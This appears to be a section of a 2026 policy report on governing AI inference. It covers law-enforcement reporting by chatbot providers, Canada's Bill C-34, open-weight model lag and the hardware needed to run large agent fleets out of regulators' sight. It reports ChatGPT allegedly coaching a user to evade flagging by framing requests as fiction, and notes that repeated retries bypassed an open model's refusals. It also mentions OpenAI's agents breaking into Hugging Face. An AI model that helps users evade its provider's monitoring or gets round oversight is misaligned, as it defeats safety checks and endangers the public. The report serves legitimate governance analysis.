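OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2025 show how often governments ask for records:

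| Type of request | Requests | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the first half of 2026, government requests to OpenAI rose to 620 for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*. The total was about 2.6 times that of the previous six months. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 160 for every government request. OpenAI says these reports can include the user's details and the illegal content itself, and that the clearing house passes them to the police. Several reports can concern one user, so the number of people reported is smaller. Even so, the state seems to receive far more information through OpenAI's reports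 than through official requests.

### Objections to keeping customer records

A dispute in Canada shows how strongly people can object to metadata collection alone. A bill approved by the House of Commons would make electronic service providers keep more customer metadata and make it easier for police to get it, in some cases without a warrant. More than 20 civil society groups, including Amnesty International, called the bill "an impending catastrophe", according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The head of one group, OpenMedia, objected to a "filing cabinet" of sensitive data on millions of people not suspected of a crime. Technology companies warned that they might withdraw some services. The government replied that Canada is the only G7 country without such a law and that police need faster access to tackle crimes such as extortion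 over WhatsApp. In late November 2026 the Senate proposed amendments, which the minister promised to examine.

Identity checks on cloud customers raise similar objections. The checks create a store of passports, addresses and ownership records that hackers would like to steal, and they make it harder for journalists or dissidents to use a service anonymously.

A high threshold for checks would spare almost all individuals, and a provider could delete a customer's documents after verification, keeping only a record of the check. A high threshold helps less with model providers, which also have to check small customers to catch anyone who spreads use over many accounts.

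### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canadian ministers that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then decided not to tell the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". Some employees had wanted to report the account, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

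The detector and the human reviewers both identified the right person, so the dispute is about the threshold for reporting. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's investigators pushed for far more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company was making each year, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. The company also worried that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Staff discussed a Texas teenager who had acted out a school shooting with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and the employees knew of no violence by him since. A lower threshold would have sent police to both young people.

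It is uncertain whether reporting the chats to police would have prevented the attack. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the attacker. The chats might have led police to act, or police might only have added them to an existing file.

The attacker kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned the first account. OpenAI found a second account only after police had released the attacker's name. On that account, ChatGPT allegedly advised the attacker to avoid being flagged by describing situations as fictional, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If that is true, ChatGPT was undermining OpenAI's own monitoring. Banning the first account without reporting it may also have made things worse, because the ban warned the user and ended OpenAI's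 monitoring of that account.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI claims to have made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times as many as before. The company gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals involved real danger.

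Courts may set a duty to report before legislators do. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed 30 more in one week around the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia sued in California on 21 September. If the plaintiffs win, providers will have a strong financial reason to report more borderline cases, however much that reduces users' privacy.

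### What Canada's bill would require

Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate chatbots as well as social media. It was still before a Commons committee on 19 November 2026, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The text published by the Parliament of Canada would impose two duties relevant to violence:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
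- The operator must tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. It must also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

The chatbot provisions do not expressly require operators to notify the police, although later regulations could add measures for these situations. Operators must publish most of their safety plans but leave out the circumstances of each notification. The bill also lets approved researchers request data from an inventory that excludes users' conversations with the chatbot.

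The bill probably covers ChatGPT and Claude. According to *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, by the law firm Osler, both meet four of the five parts of the definition. The least certain part is whether a system can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. An assistant available only to a company's own staff would probably be exempt, and it seems that much of the inference businesses buy in bulk would be too.

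Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal charity, argues in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a company can't interrupt the right conversations without scanning all of them. He expects penalties of up to 3% of global revenue to push companies to report doubtful cases to the police. Officers could then read private conversations that would otherwise require a judge's permission. The government's legal statement, in the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

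Neilson is right about the scanning, but software can interrupt a chat without storing it or showing it to anyone. The bill would also have the chatbot refer the user to help, which it can do without the company forwarding the conversation. His point about incentives is stronger, because a company that reports too little risks lawsuits and public anger, while the people it wrongly reports may never find out why the police came.

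Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that a secret threshold for reporting leaves the public unable to judge whether the system works. The bill's disclosure rules would partly solve this by showing how many people a company reported, but they don't expressly require the company to find out how many of those reports the police considered justified. Without that figure, the regulator couldn't tell whether 200 reports had identified 100 dangerous people or two.

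## Whether inference is too widely distributed to govern

Monitoring, identity checks and reporting duties all rely on a company that a government can regulate. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips deals with no such company, and someone who rents chips can choose a host in a country with looser rules. If people can easily run dangerous inference in either of these ways, the measures will raise prices and reduce privacy for ordinary customers without stopping the people regulators are worried about.

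### Why inference may escape control

A large training run works best with all its chips in one place, but separate copies of a model can answer requests from anywhere. Ord expects the growth of inference to reduce the need for huge data centres, so governments will learn less by monitoring the largest sites. He also expects customer screening and export controls to become less effective, because more companies will be able to supply the computing power a user needs. An operator could also spread its agents over 20 countries, so that each government would see only a small part of the operation.

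The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights (its parameters) permanently gives up these options, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

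The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). At that pace, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two.

Many harmful tasks need little compute, so rules aimed at large workloads could miss them. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

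### Why large-scale inference is easier to reach

The most capable models are still closed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Anyone who wants the best model must therefore get past a provider's checks or steal the weights.

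Stolen weights may also become less valuable. Ord imagines that training compute stops growing while the inference used for each task rises a hundredfold. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and $10 billion on running it. A thief offering the same service would avoid the training cost but still have to pay for inference, saving only 9% of the total. For the same reason, Ord expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to matter somewhat less, for good and ill, if performance depends on heavy inference.

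He makes an exception for people who need only a few answers. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could run a hundred times more inference on one question, which would make more models good enough. Heavy inference therefore makes large operations more dependent on chips but may make small ones more dangerous.

Ord's two main claims also have opposite implications for regulators. Heavy inference means a large operation needs more hardware in total, but the operator can spread that hardware over many modest sites. Tracking chips and customers would then be more useful than looking for big buildings.

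### How far open-weight models trail

| Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, late 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

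The general lag grew slightly while AISI's shrank, so there is no clear trend. AISI's range covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these was a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones would probably be harder to attack.

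A lag measured in months can hide a large gap in ability if closed models have just made a jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by the developer yaroslavvb, gives an example from June 2026, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index. That matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 was out by August, so a lag of six to seven months apparently puts it level with closed models from before April's jumps.

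The lag is longer for models that run on a home computer. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year. In the fuller text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Epoch gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. Epoch adds that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

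Scores from 2026 fit that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February. That was level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of the previous August, but OpenAI's o3 had passed that score at least ten months before Qwen's release. The error range on each score is about ten points wide, so the match is only approximate.

Extra inference can narrow the gap further. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues worry that attackers may therefore turn to open-weight models instead of trying to trick closed ones, and the extra tokens would do little to deter a determined attacker. But the gain was limited to certain tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 is still seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's general index, close to the average gap between open and closed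 models. GLM-5.2 also stalled in AISI's simulated attack, and more tokens didn't get it any further.

### Hardware for one agent, a hundred and a hundred thousand

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, 25 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Even one agent therefore needs several data-centre chips, which usually come in servers of eight. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on one server of Nvidia B200s, according to *AgentX*, a set of tests by the research company SemiAnalysis (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

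Serving more agents takes surprisingly few extra chips, because they can share one copy of the model. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, with inputs averaging 27,000 tokens, and counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with three-quarters of requests running at 30 tokens per second or faster. The number of chips is then:

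chips = agents ÷ agents per chip

For 100,000 agents on GB300s, this is 100,000 ÷ 57.5, or about 1,740 chips.

NVIDIA sells these chips and tuned the GB300 system itself, but other measurements are similar. Quilici and colleagues used longer inputs and ran 384 agents on eight B300s, or 48 per chip. The H200 figure is probably too low, because Artificial Analysis set up that system without the manufacturer's help and warns that it may have more room for improvement. Epoch AI's estimate that one GB300 does the agentic work of eight H200s would imply about seven agents per H200. The table uses both figures for the H200.

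The benchmark counts only the electricity that the chips and their memory use. The last column doubles that figure to allow roughly for other equipment and cooling.

| Agents | Newer chips (GB300 or B300) | Older chips (H200) | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 9–15 kilowatts |
| 100 | 8 | 16–72 | 15–77 kilowatts |
| 100,000 | About 1,740 | 14,000–71,000 | 3.3–77 megawatts |

An operator could run a hundred agents without a visible data centre. The job would take one B300 server, which could sit in an office with suitable power and cooling, or two to nine H200 servers, which would fit in a small server room.

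Running a hundred thousand agents would take a data center, but whether satellites could detect it would depend on the chips. The agents would need at least 14,000 H200s, which is more than the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites reliably detect. They could instead run on 1,740 GB300s, which would fit in 25 racks and amount to only about 4,350 H100-equivalents, so satellites might miss them. An operator using GB300s at a single site would reach the threshold for reliable detection at about 230,000 agents.

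The electricity company would still probably notice a new load of 3.3 megawatts, and the seller would know who bought the chips. But that is only 0.3% of the 1.1 gigawatts that Epoch AI gives for Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic. The operator could also hide the load inside an ordinary data centre or divide it among ten.

These measurements show that the earlier assumption of 40 agents per chip is too high for a model of this size on older hardware. The MIRI draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. That much compute in H200s could run roughly 20 to 115 such agents, not the 640 implied by the earlier assumption. Six GB300s, which would also fit under the limit, could run about 300.

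The amount of hardware needed will keep falling. If compute requirements fell as fast as prices have, the 3.3 megawatts would become 0.3 to 0.7 within a year. Requirements will probably fall more slowly, because competition and other economic forces explain part of the drop in prices. The agents would also be no more capable than today's, while closed models would have improved.

### Foreign clouds, independent hosts and volunteer networks

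Foreign clouds have plenty of capacity. Epoch AI's figures for the United States and China imply that the rest of the world got about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022. If that share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the rest of the world has about 3.6 million, which could run 25 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro at seven agents per H100-equivalent. Distance is hardly an obstacle either. A request from Europe to Singapore might take a fifth of a second longer, while the benchmark's lowest speed tier allows up to ten seconds before an answer begins.

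Most of these chips are still within reach of American law, because a US company owns them or because export rules apply to American-designed chips wherever they are. Smuggled chips are the main exception. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers at $40,000 per chip, it would amount to 80,000 chips. Even at the lowest measured rate for the H200, those chips could run more than 100,000 agents.

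Independent hosts of open-weight models can be very fast. Aigazine, a minor technology news site, reports that two American hosts, Cerebras and Fireworks, served GLM-4.7 at about 1,445 and around 430 tokens per second respectively. There seem to be no reliable figures on how much traffic such hosts handle. The hosts are ordinary businesses with bank accounts and rented chips, so a government could require them to check large customers. But many hosts offer the same model, so a customer who fails one host's check can switch to another host within minutes. To be useful, the rules would therefore have to cover nearly all hosts, including those abroad.

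In a volunteer network, people lend their own graphics cards over the internet. Estimates of these networks' size are hard to find, but their speed is easier to judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need at least 25 gaming cards to hold its parameters, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each transfer over the internet took 40 milliseconds, the network would produce one token per second for each agent, so a chain of 10,000 tokens would take almost three hours. Petals, a volunteer system that researchers released in 2022, also produced about one token per second with a model of 176 billion parameters.

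Volunteers could avoid this delay by running a complete small model on each card. A hundred thousand cards could then run at least 100,000 agents as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, and there would be no data centre to find. Buying that many cards new would cost up to $250 million, but volunteers already own theirs, and a criminal might hijack other people's. Recruiting that many volunteers would be hard to keep secret. Once such a network existed, controls on inference would have little effect on it, though internet companies and police could still try to disrupt its coordinating servers.

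Ansari considers models run on users' own hardware a gap in inference controls, and cites an argument that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Governing hardware could mean tracking data-centre chips. Extending the same controls to gaming cards would affect millions of people and seems unlikely.

### Which threats need the most compute

A regulator has three broad ways to reduce a threat. It can control inference through providers and chip owners, control weights through security and decisions about release, or protect the likely targets. The best choice depends heavily on how much compute the threat needs:

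| Threat | Approximate compute | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| A few dangerous answers about a pathogen | Up to a few million tokens; one card or server | Weights |
| One attempt to break into a network | Up to 100 million tokens; part of one server | Targets |
| Personal messages to a million people a day | 1 billion tokens a day; about 6 chips | Targets |
| 10,000 break-in attempts in a week | 1 trillion tokens; about 160 chips | Targets, then inference |
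| Copying a closed model from its answers | Tens of billions of tokens from one provider | Inference |
| 100,000 agents doing AI research | 1,740 to 71,000 chips | Inference |

For a few dangerous answers, a provider's filters work only while every model that can give those answers is closed. The decision to publish weights is therefore the last chance to reliably stop the answers from spreading. A developer could first test the model at a high inference budget and withhold it if the results were alarming, but governments don't consistently require this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. After publication, the main defence is protecting targets, for instance by having companies that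 make DNA to order check what their customers request.

The estimate for mass break-ins comes from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.2*, which measured 10,382 tokens per second on one AMD MI355X chip, at $0.04 per million tokens. A trillion tokens would take 160 such chips about a week and cost around $40,000. At AISI's estimate of $46 per run, buying the same tokens from the model's developer would cost $460,000. A cloud company or host might notice either purchase, but many legitimate customers buy as much. Fixing software flaws works against every attacker, whichever model they use and whichever country they run it in.

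The million messages need so little compute that limits on inference would barely affect them. Social media and email companies are in a better position to detect them, because they can see thousands of accounts sending similar messages even if the wording differs.

Inference controls work best against model copying and automated research. Someone copying a model has to get its answers from one company, which can link accounts and cut them off. A research operation with 100,000 agents has to obtain and power at least 1,740 of the newest chips for months, and its operators would probably want far more. To use the best models, they also need closed weights, so security at the leading laboratories is a second barrier. A developer that already has both the weights and the chips faces neither barrier, so outsiders would have to rely on reporting and inspection.

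Open-weight models can also help protect targets. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

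Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though such polls could miss attacks on companies and hospitals. AISI estimates that open models match the hacking ability of closed models four to seven months after the closed models are released, which gives a hospital that long to prepare.
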